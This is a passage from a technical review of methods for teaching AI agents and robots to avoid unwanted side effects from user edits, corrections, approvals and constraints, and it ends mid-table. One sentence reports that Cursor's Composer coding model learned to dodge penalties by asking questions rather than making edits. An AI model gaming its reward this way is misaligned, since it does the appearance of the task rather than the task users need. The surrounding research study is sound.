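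Deleting code also takes so little effort that a deletion implies almost no minimum level of harm. A developer might remove an unnecessary comment as readily as a change that would have broken the product. The effort someone puts into a repair, such as an afternoon spent restoring a database, would be more informative, but the survival rate doesn't measure effort.

### Learning from edits

When people edit a draft, they clean up what they didn't want and show what they wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for writing assistants to learn from these edits. In its framework, PRELUDE, an agent drafts a text and the user edits it. PRELUDE measures the user's effort by *edit distance*, the fewest word pieces someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version.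 The agent tries to keep the total edit distance low over many rounds.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It finds the past tasks most similar to the current one and merges the preferences it inferred from them into one description.
2. The agent writes a draft that follows this description.
3. If the user changes more than a set amount, a language model writes a short explanation of the edit, such as "prefers bullet points". Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used.
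4. It stores the result for future tasks.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user. The user wanted different styles for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news, and the agent had to work out which style applied. The table shows total edit distances. For methods with several versions, it shows the best version's result on each task.

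| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| Past edits shown to the model as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. For summaries, learning a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing. The same problem could arise with side-effect norms. An agent that sees someone restore a deleted log file in one project may wrongly conclude that it should keep all log files in every project.

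The tests with people were small. Seven people compared pairs of summaries, and in 73.3 percent of pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that shows past edits. Three others edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers had given them, so they were not cleaning up text they needed themselves.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) identifies several problems with using edits as evidence of preferences. If the user changes nothing, the draft may match all of their preferences or only most of them. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how well the agent understands the user. Its correlation with the accuracy of the inferred preferences was only −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The draft also influences what the user writes, so the final version may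 contain things they would never have chosen themselves.

Their own method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user writes independently. It drafts its own version of a text, compares the two, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again. It then drops any preference that the user's earlier texts don't support. PROSE outperformed CIPHER by 33 percent on their benchmark, which also used a simulated user. But it needs examples of the user doing the task alone, which an agent may not have if the user has delegated the task.

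People also often repair only part of what bothers them. An owner might brush off the worst of the dirt and leave the rest. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* by simulating a thorough user, who fixes everything, and a partial one, who fixes only some things each time. An agent can learn from an edit in three ways: it can imitate the edited version, learn only that it is better than the original, or try to reduce the amount of editing. They analysed all three mathematically and tested the first two. The table shows the edit distance per word of the agent's draft after training on each kind of user's edits. The test user was always thorough.

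| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited version to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among these three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

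For summaries, imitation helped when the training edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. An agent that imitates a half-cleaned rug learns that the owner wants some dirt on it, while one that compares the rug before and after cleaning learns only that she prefers less dirt. The comparison method did better with partial edits, as predicted, but with thorough edits to summaries it was worse than no training. Choosing among the trained models during use had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method.

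Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on how real users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made the agent's edits 2.28 percent more likely to persist in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less likely. At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

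These methods mainly learn how to do the requested work better. They could also learn a preference such as "leave the settings files alone" from a user restoring one of those files, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Tidying robots and undo commands

There is little direct evidence on robots that learn from cleanup. In existing research, tidying robots mostly learn from how people have already arranged their things. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) describes a robot that predicts where a person wants an object, based on how that person and others have arranged similar ones. The system in *My House, My Rules* (2021) observes a home, summarises the user's preferences as a list of numbers, and uses them to arrange new objects and rooms. Both are forms of inference from the state, because the robot learns from arrangements it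 did not disturb.

The robot would learn something different if it put a mug in a cupboard and the owner moved the mug back to her desk. That would show that she preferred the mug on her desk strongly enough to fetch it, and that the robot had caused the problem. She might also want the robot not to touch the mug at all. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) covers part of this by having a robot learn when not to place an object, as well as where to place it.

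Some software treats undoing as feedback. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model judges whether a user's next message is positive or negative about what the agent just did, and "undo" is one sign of a negative reaction. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests pieces of text for prompts based on the user's past prompts. If the user often removes a piece in some situation, the tool suggests it less in similar situations. *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020) mentions an earlier proposal for an undo function that gives a reversible feedback signal to agents that learn by trial and error.

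An undo often reverses more than the user objected to. If an agent fixes a bug and also reformats the whole file, one command may reverse both changes. The user might have wanted the fix but not the formatting, and an agent that treats the undo as a rejection of both would wrongly learn that the fix was unwanted. Letting people undo each change separately would make their reactions easier to interpret.

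### Moving the rug

Instead of cleaning the rug after every delivery, the owner can move it out of the robot's way. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, call this *environment shaping*. The robot plans its route and shows the owner some examples. If the harm exceeds what she will tolerate, she chooses the change to the room with the highest value of

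$$U=(\text{harm before}-\text{harm after})-\text{cost of the change}$$

The robot then plans a new route. If it can no longer do its task well enough, she reverses the change and tries another.

This applies the cleanup rule to future harm. In the simulation, each push over the rug has a penalty of 5. Covering the rug has a penalty of 0.2 per square, and removing it has a penalty of 0.4 per square. If the robot makes three pushes over a 12-square rug, the net benefit is $15-2.4=12.6$ for covering the rug and $15-4.8=10.2$ for removing it, so the owner covers it.

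Moving the rug once can also spare the owner dirt from many deliveries. If she spends ten minutes moving it and expects 100 more deliveries, this shows only that she minds the dirt from each one more than losing six seconds. Spending ten minutes cleaning after one delivery would show that she minded that dirt more than losing ten minutes. An agent that learns from a rearrangement therefore has to estimate how often the owner expected the problem to recur.

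In the box-pushing simulation, the simulated owner needed at most five example routes to find a change that prevented the damage. When the robot learned only which specific actions she disapproved of, it did no better than with no feedback, because it often replaced those actions with others that were just as bad. It did better when it generalised from her feedback to new situations. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, changes to the roads helped all the cars at once, while feedback had to reach each car separately.

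Environment shaping works even if the robot has no feature for dirt. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that it can eliminate side effects that were unavoidable in the original room, which feedback cannot do. But the owner must be able to change the room, and the method is only for harms that aren't dangerous. The robot also learns nothing about dirt, so it will dirty the rug again if the cover comes off. A new robot that infers preferences from the state of the room may never find out why the cover was put there.

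### What people say they would tolerate

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people online about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor and a self-driving car that hits potholes at speed or brakes sharply at stop signs. They analysed 180 valid responses for each scenario.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for potholes, 57% for braking |
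| Trust in the system unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may suffer if the problem continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would make a change to prevent it | 74% (a protective sheet) | 93% (a pothole sensor) |
| Would buy the item, of those willing to use it | 64% ($10) | 62% ($50) |

Many people who tolerate water on the wall may never wipe it off or complain, even though they would prefer a dry wall. An agent that learns only from cleanup would tend to miss mild harms like this, even when they affect many people.

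The answers also show why effort is informative. About three quarters of participants said they would put up a protective sheet, but only about 48 percent of all participants said they would also pay $10 for it. Nobody in the survey actually had to buy a sheet or put one up. In slides on the survey, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian reports that people were also generally willing to let the system do its task less efficiently to avoid side effects, for example by taking a longer route. They were more willing to accept this from the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads.

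## Turning reactions into a penalty and planning with it

Suppose the owner of the rug will accept a longer route if it keeps the rug clean. Her robot still has to predict which of its actions will leave dirt, and it needs to know how much longer the route may be. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed a method for this, which Saisubramanian and colleagues described in full in 2022. It has three steps:

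1. The robot collects reactions to some of its actions.
2. It fits a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has reacted to.
3. It plans again, with the task first and side effects second.

The model in the second step is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing tests, its two features were whether the robot was pushing the box and what kind of surface lay underneath. It did not use the robot's location, so a reaction on one square of rug changed the predicted penalty on every square with the same surface.

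The robot stores this learned penalty separately from the reward for its task. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) points out that if designers instead rebuilt the whole model whenever someone reported a side effect, they would have to test the whole system again. Separate scores also mean nobody has to convert minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug into the same unit.

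### How much worse the task may go

**Slack** is the amount by which the agent may do its task worse than the best possible in order to avoid side effects. Saisubramanian gives an example in which the best plan costs 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent may use any plan that costs up to 15. Among those plans, it picks the one with the least predicted harm. For the box-pushing robot, the choice might look like this, with a penalty of 5 for each push over the rug:

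| Route | Steps | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 10 | 15 |
| Over one corner of the rug | 12 | 5 |
| Round the rug | 14 | 0 |
| Through the next room | 17 | 0 |

With a slack of 5, the robot goes round the rug. With a slack of 3, it may take at most 13 steps, so it crosses the corner. With no slack, it goes straight across it. If two allowed routes cause equal harm, the robot takes the quicker one.

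The robot can also work out the least slack it needs to cause no harm. It finds the best plan, removes every action that its model predicts will cause harm, and plans again. The slack it needs is the difference between the two plans' costs, here 14 − 10 = 4. If the owner isn't willing to wait that long, she can set a lower slack.

One weakness is that the robot will use all its slack even for a small improvement. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where a slack of 25 percent leaves a penalty of 3 and a slack of 50 percent removes it. On a 100-minute task, a robot with the larger slack might take another 25 minutes to avoid a harm smaller than one push over the rug. They suggest showing the user several plans with different amounts of slack. Choosing between plans seems easier for most people than picking a number in advance.

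There is a more serious problem in how the planner applies the limit. It doesn't compare whole routes with the slack, $\delta$. Instead, at each step it allows only actions that are worse than the best one by at most

$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This keeps the total loss within the slack, but it can rule out good plans that are also within it. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, demonstrated this in a tiny room where the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box. Wrapping cost 5 and the slack was 5, so the robot could afford it. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the limit at each step was only 0.05. The planner therefore ruled out wrapping, and the robot dirtied the rug even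 when it had a perfect model of the harm. A planner that applied the slack to the whole plan wrapped the box.

In a larger room, the step-by-step planner dirtied the rug in about 97 percent of runs, even with a slack of 25 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the good results Saisubramanian and colleagues reported in 2022 for a similar planner and task. They used $\gamma=0.95$, which makes the limit at each step five times as large, but that would still be far too small to allow wrapping. Applying the slack to the whole plan is safer and closer to what a user probably means by "up to five minutes longer".

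### When no allowed route avoids the harm

If carpet covers the whole floor, removing every harmful action leaves the robot with no way to deliver the box. The slack calculation then returns infinity, and a person has to choose a limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15 percent of the task's expected cost in their tests of such cases, because avoiding harm in other problems usually took less slack than that. This is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from problems where harm could be avoided, so it doesn't show how much delay people would accept when some harm is unavoidable.

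Within the limit, the robot reduces the harm as far as it can. Suppose part of the carpet is white, with a penalty of 10 per push, and part is hard-wearing, with a penalty of 5. The robot has three routes:

| Route | Pushes over white carpet | Pushes over hard-wearing carpet | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 11 steps | 3 | 8 | 70 |
| 13 steps | 0 | 13 | 65 |

With 15 percent slack, the robot may take up to 11.5 steps, so it chooses the second route. This works only if the robot has learned that dirt on white carpet is worse. If its owner has disapproved of every push, the robot gives every push the same penalty of 10. The 11-step route then appears to cause a harm of 110, and the robot stays on the white carpet.

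### What each kind of feedback leaves out

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways to collect the reactions. With most of them, the robot doesn't learn how bad an action was, so it gives every unacceptable action the highest penalty in the problem.

| Feedback | How the robot uses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | It asks about random actions and records the number | Few people can give an accurate number |
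| Strict approval | It asks about random actions, and the person rejects all harmful ones | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | It asks about random actions, and the person rejects only severely harmful ones | The robot never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | It treats every action except the person's choice as harmful in that state | Other actions may have been fine, and someone has to watch constantly |
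| Demonstrations | It treats its own planned action as harmful wherever the person did something else | The person may have had another reason, and the robot learns nothing about places they didn't go |
| Exploration | It tries random actions, usually in a simulator, and records the penalties | Someone has to program the penalties into the simulator |

Corrections and demonstrations also give a biased sample of situations, because each situation follows from the last along a single route. Approval avoids this because people judge actions in random situations, but they may find an action hard to judge without seeing what the robot is trying to do.

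The tests used two simulations on 15-by-15 grids, with five layouts each. In one, the robot pushed a box over surfaces that caused mild, severe or no harm. In the other, a car could drive through puddles quickly, at a cost of 1 per step, or slowly, at a cost of 2. Splashing had a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby.

When the harm was avoidable, corrections needed the fewest reactions to reduce it. Exact penalties and strict approval also reduced it greatly, but needed about 500 answers. Lenient approval did worse because it left out mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help, partly because the person sometimes showed a route that was too slow for the robot's slack. When the harm was unavoidable, strict approval lost its advantage for the same reason as in the carpet example.

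Exploration worked well whether the robot chose random actions 10, 50 or 90 percent of the time. It mostly learned about places near its usual route, which were the places it needed to know about. But in a real home, the robot would dirty the rug to learn about it. Training in a simulator avoids that, but then the designer has to know about the dirt beforehand.

None of these kinds of feedback helped much when the robot's model lacked the relevant feature. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type, so the robot knew only whether it was pushing the box. It then received contradictory reactions to what looked like the same action. If three pushes in ten cross a rug and have a penalty of 5, and the rest have none, its best prediction is a penalty of 1.5 for every push. The robot then has a reason to push the box less often, but no reason to go around the rug.

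A model can also have the right features and learn the wrong connection between them. Saisubramanian (2024) warns in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* that the learned reward may only correlate with what the person wants. When the agent misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether the learning or the planning was at fault.

### Choosing where and how to ask

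Each kind of feedback misses different things, so a robot could ask for more than one kind. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses both which situations to ask about and which kind of feedback to request.

The robot first converts all feedback to three labels, no harm, mild harm and severe harm, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. An action the person approves gets 0, and one they reject gets 10, or 5 if they say the harm was mild. The robot can also ask which of two actions is safer. It then labels the one the person didn't choose as severe harm, even if both were harmless. In one test, it treated actions as harmful if they led somewhere other than where the person was looking.

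To decide where to ask, the robot groups situations with similar features. In a room with vases, the groups might be squares with no vase, squares with a vase on carpet, and squares with a vase on a hard floor. After each round of questions, it compares the labels it has received, $p$, with the labels its model predicted beforehand, $q$. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

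$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A large divergence means the model was wrong about that group, so the robot asks more about it in the next round. If the three groups have 10, 20 and 70 percent of the total divergence and the robot can ask about 20 situations, it picks 2, 4 and 14 from them respectively. It always asks about at least one situation in each group.

To decide how to ask, it picks the kind of feedback, $f$, with the highest value of

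$$\frac{\psi_f}{V_f\,C_f}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi_f$ is the probability that the person will give this kind of feedback, $C_f$ is the effort it takes them, $t$ is the current round number, and $n_f$ is how many times the robot has already received this feedback. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $V_f$ is the divergence between the person's labels and the model's predictions *after* the model has learned from those labels.

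Because $V_f$ is in the denominator, a low value makes a kind of feedback more attractive. Anand and Saisubramanian's earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects in Autonomous Agents* (2024), uses the same formula and explains that a lower value means the feedback helped the robot learn. The formula looks like a mistake because they call $V_f$ the information gain, which suggests that higher is better. But a low $V_f$ shows only that the model can reproduce the labels it received, which it could also do if the labels were crude.

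The square root gives a bonus to kinds of feedback that the robot has rarely tried. The workshop paper assumes that demonstrations have a probability of 0.6 and a cost of 5, and that corrections with a severity rating have a probability of 0.65 and a cost of 6. Suppose $V_f$ is 0.5 for demonstrations and 0.2 for rated corrections. In round 10, the robot has received one demonstration and four rated corrections, and the values (using natural logarithms) are

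$$\begin{aligned}\text{demonstrations: } & 0.24+1.52=1.76\\ \text{rated corrections: } & 0.54+0.76=1.30\end{aligned}$$

so it asks for another demonstration. By round 50, it might have received 10 demonstrations and 20 rated corrections. The bonuses have shrunk, the values are 0.87 and 0.98, and the robot asks for a rated correction.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulations:

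- **City navigation.** A robot damages grass by driving over it, and the harm is severe if the grass has puddles.
- **Vases.** Breaking a vase on carpet is mild, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- **Box pushing.** The robot can avoid harm in hazardous areas by wrapping the box.
- **Freeway.** In this Atari game a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and the robot learned from recordings of what human players did and where they looked.

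Harm was unavoidable in the first two. In all four, the method did about as well as or better than the alternatives, which included always asking for the kind of feedback that took the least effort and always asking for the kind the person was most likely to give.

The workshop paper counts the side effects in slightly different versions of three of these simulations. In this table, the comparison method chooses feedback by how reliably the person gives each kind.

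| Average side effects (mild / severe) | No learning | Comparison method | Adaptive querying | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases, avoidable | 3.68 / 4.22 | 1.44 / 0.90 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.03 |
| Vases, unavoidable | 6.78 / 4.83 | 0.82 / 5.14 | 0.66 / 1.33 | 1.97 / 1.09 |
| Box pushing | 14.40 / 5.11 | 18.61 / 0.51 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Freeway (all severe) | 751.8 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

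It also reports how often the learned model predicted the right label:

| Feedback | Vases, avoidable | Vases, unavoidable | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 71% | 65% | 62% |
| Approval, with or without severity | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Corrections | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| Corrections with severity | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Adaptive querying | 96% | 91% | 84% |

A person willing to correct the robot every time and rate each mistake would therefore teach it more than adaptive querying does. Adaptive querying is meant for people who won't do that. But in the simulation, a correction took less effort with a severity rating (6) than without one (8), and the same was true of approval. This seems backwards, because the rating is extra work.

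Accuracy can also be misleading when harm is rare. In Freeway, a model trained on gaze was right 98.7 percent of the time but identified none of the dangerous situations. Only about 4,000 of the 304,000 situations were dangerous, so a model that always predicted "no harm" would get the same score.

The better order of feedback also depended on the task. In box pushing, demonstrations followed by corrections reduced harm with fewer questions, while in the room where vases were bound to break, starting with corrections worked better. A designer could hardly know the better order in advance, which is a good reason to let the robot choose as it learns.

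Unlike the three-step method, adaptive querying has no slack setting to limit how much the task's cost can rise. The robot adds the task reward and the learned penalty with equal weights, so it will take up to five extra steps to avoid each mild harm, however many such detours there are. In the later tests with vases, the average cost of the task rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54 for a robot with full knowledge of the harm. An owner willing to accept a 15 percent increase would have set the limit at about 41.

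All versions of the method assume that feedback, when given, is immediate and accurate. This is a strong assumption because real trainers take a fraction of a second to react, and they judge the robot by what they have come to expect. The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), includes a pilot study with 12 people in a simulated grid and a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to move a block without hitting a cardboard box or a glass bowl. It concludes that the method is practical and effective with a physical robot. But the harm in the robot arm study was a visible collision, which is easier to judge quickly and correctly than most side effects.

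### Harm that depends on a sequence of actions

So far, each action has had its own fixed penalty. But a passenger might not mind a self-driving car splashing through one puddle, yet be annoyed if it does so for half the journey. A fixed penalty per puddle can't represent this, because it counts the first splash as heavily as the tenth. The planner could include the number of splashes in its description of each situation, but a count from 0 to 50 makes the planning problem 51 times as large.

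Srivastava and colleagues instead use a **finite state controller**, a small machine with a fixed number of states, called nodes, that summarises what has happened so far. At each step, the car reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no facts: whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether there is one without, whether the car is going fast, and whether it has arrived. The controller moves between nodes depending on these facts. At the end of the journey, it predicts whether the harm was mild, severe or absent.

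The controller learns from complete journeys, each labelled once by a person. This suits late reactions, since the passenger can wait until the end and needn't say which puddle was the problem. The labels don't specify which node the controller should have been in at each step, so the learning algorithm alternates between estimating the nodes and adjusting the rules for moving between them until the labels are as likely as possible.

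In the driving test, mild harm meant splashing through puddles for more than a quarter of the journey with nobody nearby, and severe harm meant splashing pedestrians. In the box-pushing test, harm was mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. For driving, a controller with seven nodes predicted the harm correctly for 89 percent of new journeys after training on 300. For box pushing, one with eight nodes was correct 91 percent of the time after training on only 75 runs.

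The agent then plans with the situation and the controller's node together, so that it can take its own history into account. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best task value, $V^\pi$, that satisfies two kinds of limit:

$$V^*-V^\pi\le\zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_c(\pi)\le\alpha_c$$

Here $V^*$ is the best possible value, $\zeta$ is the slack, $F_c(\pi)$ is the expected frequency of harm of kind $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is how often the user will tolerate it.

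When both tolerances were zero, the car avoided all harm with a slack of 15 percent. The box-pushing robot avoided all harm with 20 percent, but the planner found no solution for it with 15. With a slack of 20 or 25 percent, the older task-first planner caused severe harm in 94 to 99 percent of runs, partly because it can't represent this kind of harm and partly because of its limit on each step.

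The controller can still learn only from the facts someone has chosen to give it. If the passenger gets angry when the car splashes cyclists, but the list of facts mentions only pedestrians, the labels will look inconsistent. Srivastava and colleagues also assumed the labels were correct and left noisy ones to future work.

Harm can also depend on what several agents do together. For example, twenty delivery robots may wear a path across a lawn even if one would leave no trace. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) extend task-first planning with slack to cases where agents have independent tasks but their combined actions determine the side effects. In two simulations, agents did better when they coordinated to avoid side effects than when each acted alone.

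### Penalties and constraints

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. In the rug example, the route over the rug scores −25 and the route round it −14. If the robot also earns 20 points for arriving within 10 steps, the route over the rug scores −5 and the robot takes it. Task-first planning doesn't prevent this, because going round the rug would now make the task score 24 points worse, which is more than a slack of 5 allows. Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend putting the task first only when the harm isn't dangerous, and say that the order may have to change when safety is at stake.

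A **constraint** is a limit the robot must respect however large the reward for breaking it. A robot that may never push a box over the rug has to go round it. If the rug covers the whole floor, no plan satisfies the constraint, and a robot that follows it strictly has to stop. Zhang and colleagues' robot does this when it learns that no safe plan exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping is no use when people want the task done with as little harm as possible.

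Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show how an agent can learn a constraint from reactions. Every action in a given situation has a cost of either 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), and the agent must keep its total cost below a known limit. A person watches a complete run, and the system then divides it into segments. The person labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The researchers prefer yes-or-no labels because people are less consistent when giving numbers.

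The agent then has to work out which steps in an unsafe segment were to blame. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. But if each of 50 steps has a probability of 0.9, the product is only about 0.005, and such tiny numbers make training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its whole segment. If a step appears $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of the probability that it is safe is

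$$p=\frac{g}{g+b}$$

and the agent treats it as unsafe if $p$ is below one half. Pushing a box over the rug never appears in a safe segment, so $p$ is zero. Pushing it over the bare floor beside the rug might appear in 10 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, just because the robot usually crosses the rug soon afterwards. Then $p$ is 0.25, and the agent wrongly avoids the bare floor too.

These mistakes all make the robot too cautious. If the labels are correct and cover every situation, a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. But if the strip of bare floor is the only way round the rug, the mistake could leave the robot with no allowed route. The same error in a penalty would only make that route less attractive. Shorter segments reduce the problem but require more labels.

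To save the person's time, the agent asks about a run only if it includes enough situations the person has not yet judged, so it asks less often as training goes on. In several simulated robot and driving tasks, agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents that knew the true penalty.

The agent's training method turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose weight rises for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. A large reward may outweigh the penalty early in training, but the weight keeps growing until the agent changes its behaviour, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. Someone still has to choose the limit, because a label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't determine how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable in total.

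Srivastava and colleagues' method sets a separate limit for each kind of harm, so the user could forbid splashing pedestrians altogether and allow mild splashing on one journey in five. If no plan satisfies every limit, the agent could tell the user how much more slack or how much more mild harm it would need, and let them decide which to accept.

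## Learning from complaints made to language-model agents

A person who can only label an agent's behaviour safe or unsafe has to give many labels before the agent can tell what the unsafe cases have in common. If the agent understands language, one complaint may be enough. Suppose a coding agent frees up disk space by deleting yesterday's log file, and the user writes, "Don't delete logs, I need them to trace crashes. Anything older than a month can go." The user has named the effect, the reason they mind it and an exception.

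The agent would have learned much less from a bare "no". Suppose the agent describes each file by four yes-or-no features, such as whether the file is a log and whether it is more than a month old. The user's rule might depend on any of the four, so one refusal is consistent with $2^4=16$ rules, from "never delete anything" to "never delete a file with exactly these features". Each further yes or no halves that number at best, so the agent needs at least four more answers to find the right rule. The user's reason also helps, because it suggests that the user would mind losing crash reports, which the complaint didn't mention.

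### What a few extra words add

Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, used a simple simulation to measure the value of extra words in a correction. Their motivating example is a robot that wipes tables. It should press hard to remove marker pen, but wiping almonds that way scatters them. A teacher might then say "no, wipe almonds gently", or just "no, gently". The shorter version is a *partial correction*, because it leaves out which feature of the situation called for gentleness.

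In the simulation, coloured shapes stand in for almonds and marker, and the agent chooses the speed, energy and direction of an abstract movement. At first it doesn't know any colour words or which movements count as gentle, but it assumes that every correction is true and relevant. If it has just handled a red square slowly and the teacher says "no, quickly", it can infer that there is a rule about red things, squares or red squares.

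For each possible rule, the agent counts the evidence for it, $\alpha$, and against it, $\beta$, and believes the rule with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Suppose all three rules start with one count on each side. The correction raises each probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If the agent next handles a red circle slowly and the teacher says "yes", the rule about red things falls back to 1/2. If it then handles a blue square slowly and hears "no, quickly" again, the rule about squares rises to 3/4. (The full method also allows for the agent's uncertainty about which objects are red.)

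Appelgren and Lascarides counted how often the teacher had to correct the agent in runs of 100 situations. In one experiment, the teacher expressed half of the rules only partially. An agent that learned just from "yes" and "no" needed 16 corrections on average, while one that learned from the whole sentence needed 11. In a second experiment, the teacher always stated the full rule, and the averages were 10 and 5. An agent acting at random also needed fewer corrections in the second experiment (16 instead of 31), so the drop from 11 to 5 doesn't measure how much the fuller wording helped. Approval was also useful, since an agent that ignored "yes" in the first experiment needed 13 corrections instead of 11.

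This was a small test, with five runs per experiment, and the agent was not a language model. The researchers had built the logic of corrections into it by hand. Language models can already interpret "gently", but a model that follows a correction in one session may repeat the mistake in the next. Developers can address this by storing the complaint as a rule for the agent to use later, or by training the model to behave differently.

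### Turning complaints into stored rules

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent and stores rules, leaving the agent's model unchanged. After each message from the user, a second language model judges whether the message contains a correction that might matter again. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to. It must base any rule it proposes on the user's own words, which the system keeps with the rule.

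TellOnce then decides whether the correction should last and where it applies. Some of the examples below involve dependencies, the outside software packages a program needs. An unrequested dependency is a side effect many developers mind.

| What the user writes | What TellOnce does |
|---|---|
| "Refactor this file" | Stores nothing, because this is only a task |
| "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" | Stores nothing, because the limit is temporary |
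| "In this project, do not add new dependencies" | Stores a rule for this project |
| "Be detailed this time", after asking for concise answers | Keeps the stored rule about concise answers |
| "From now on, be more detailed" | Changes the stored rule |

If the meaning or scope is still unclear, the system retrieves up to five earlier passages from the session and tries once more. If that fails, it stores no rule. This caution seems right for side effects, since a rule with the wrong scope could cause new ones.

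The next step is to reconcile the correction with older rules, since the correction may repeat a rule, narrow it, add an exception or replace it. TellOnce revises the existing rule where possible, so that contradictory notes don't accumulate, and drops a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. Stored notes can still become broader than the complaints they came from.

Finally, the system tries to build a check for each rule. An ordinary program can check simple requirements, such as a word limit. A language model checks rules that need interpretation, using a description of what counts as following or breaking the rule and what evidence it needs. If no reliable check is possible, the agent still receives the rule as guidance. If the rule itself is ambiguous, TellOnce switches it off.

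For example, a user might ask the agent to preserve comments in one project that explain why a workaround is needed, such as a comment explaining that the program retries a connection because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent only rewords the explanation. If nobody recorded the original comment, the result is "unknown", which counts neither as following the rule nor as breaking it.

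Before using a check, TellOnce writes three to nine test cases for it. A separate call to the language model labels these cases without access to the expected answers, and the system then runs the check on each one. The check passes only if every result matches. If it fails, it can be revised up to three times.

The harms a check can prevent depend on when it runs. TellOnce can check a proposed action, a finished file or the agent's final reply. Checking the finished file is early enough to catch a missing comment, because the agent can put it back. But if the agent is about to delete the only copy of something, the check must come before the action to help.

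### Why seeing a rule is not enough

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether agents follow corrections they can already see. They examined 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks. One was based on a complaint that the agent had again left debug files behind. The task descriptions omitted the preferences, and six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

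| Help from past corrections | Checks passed |
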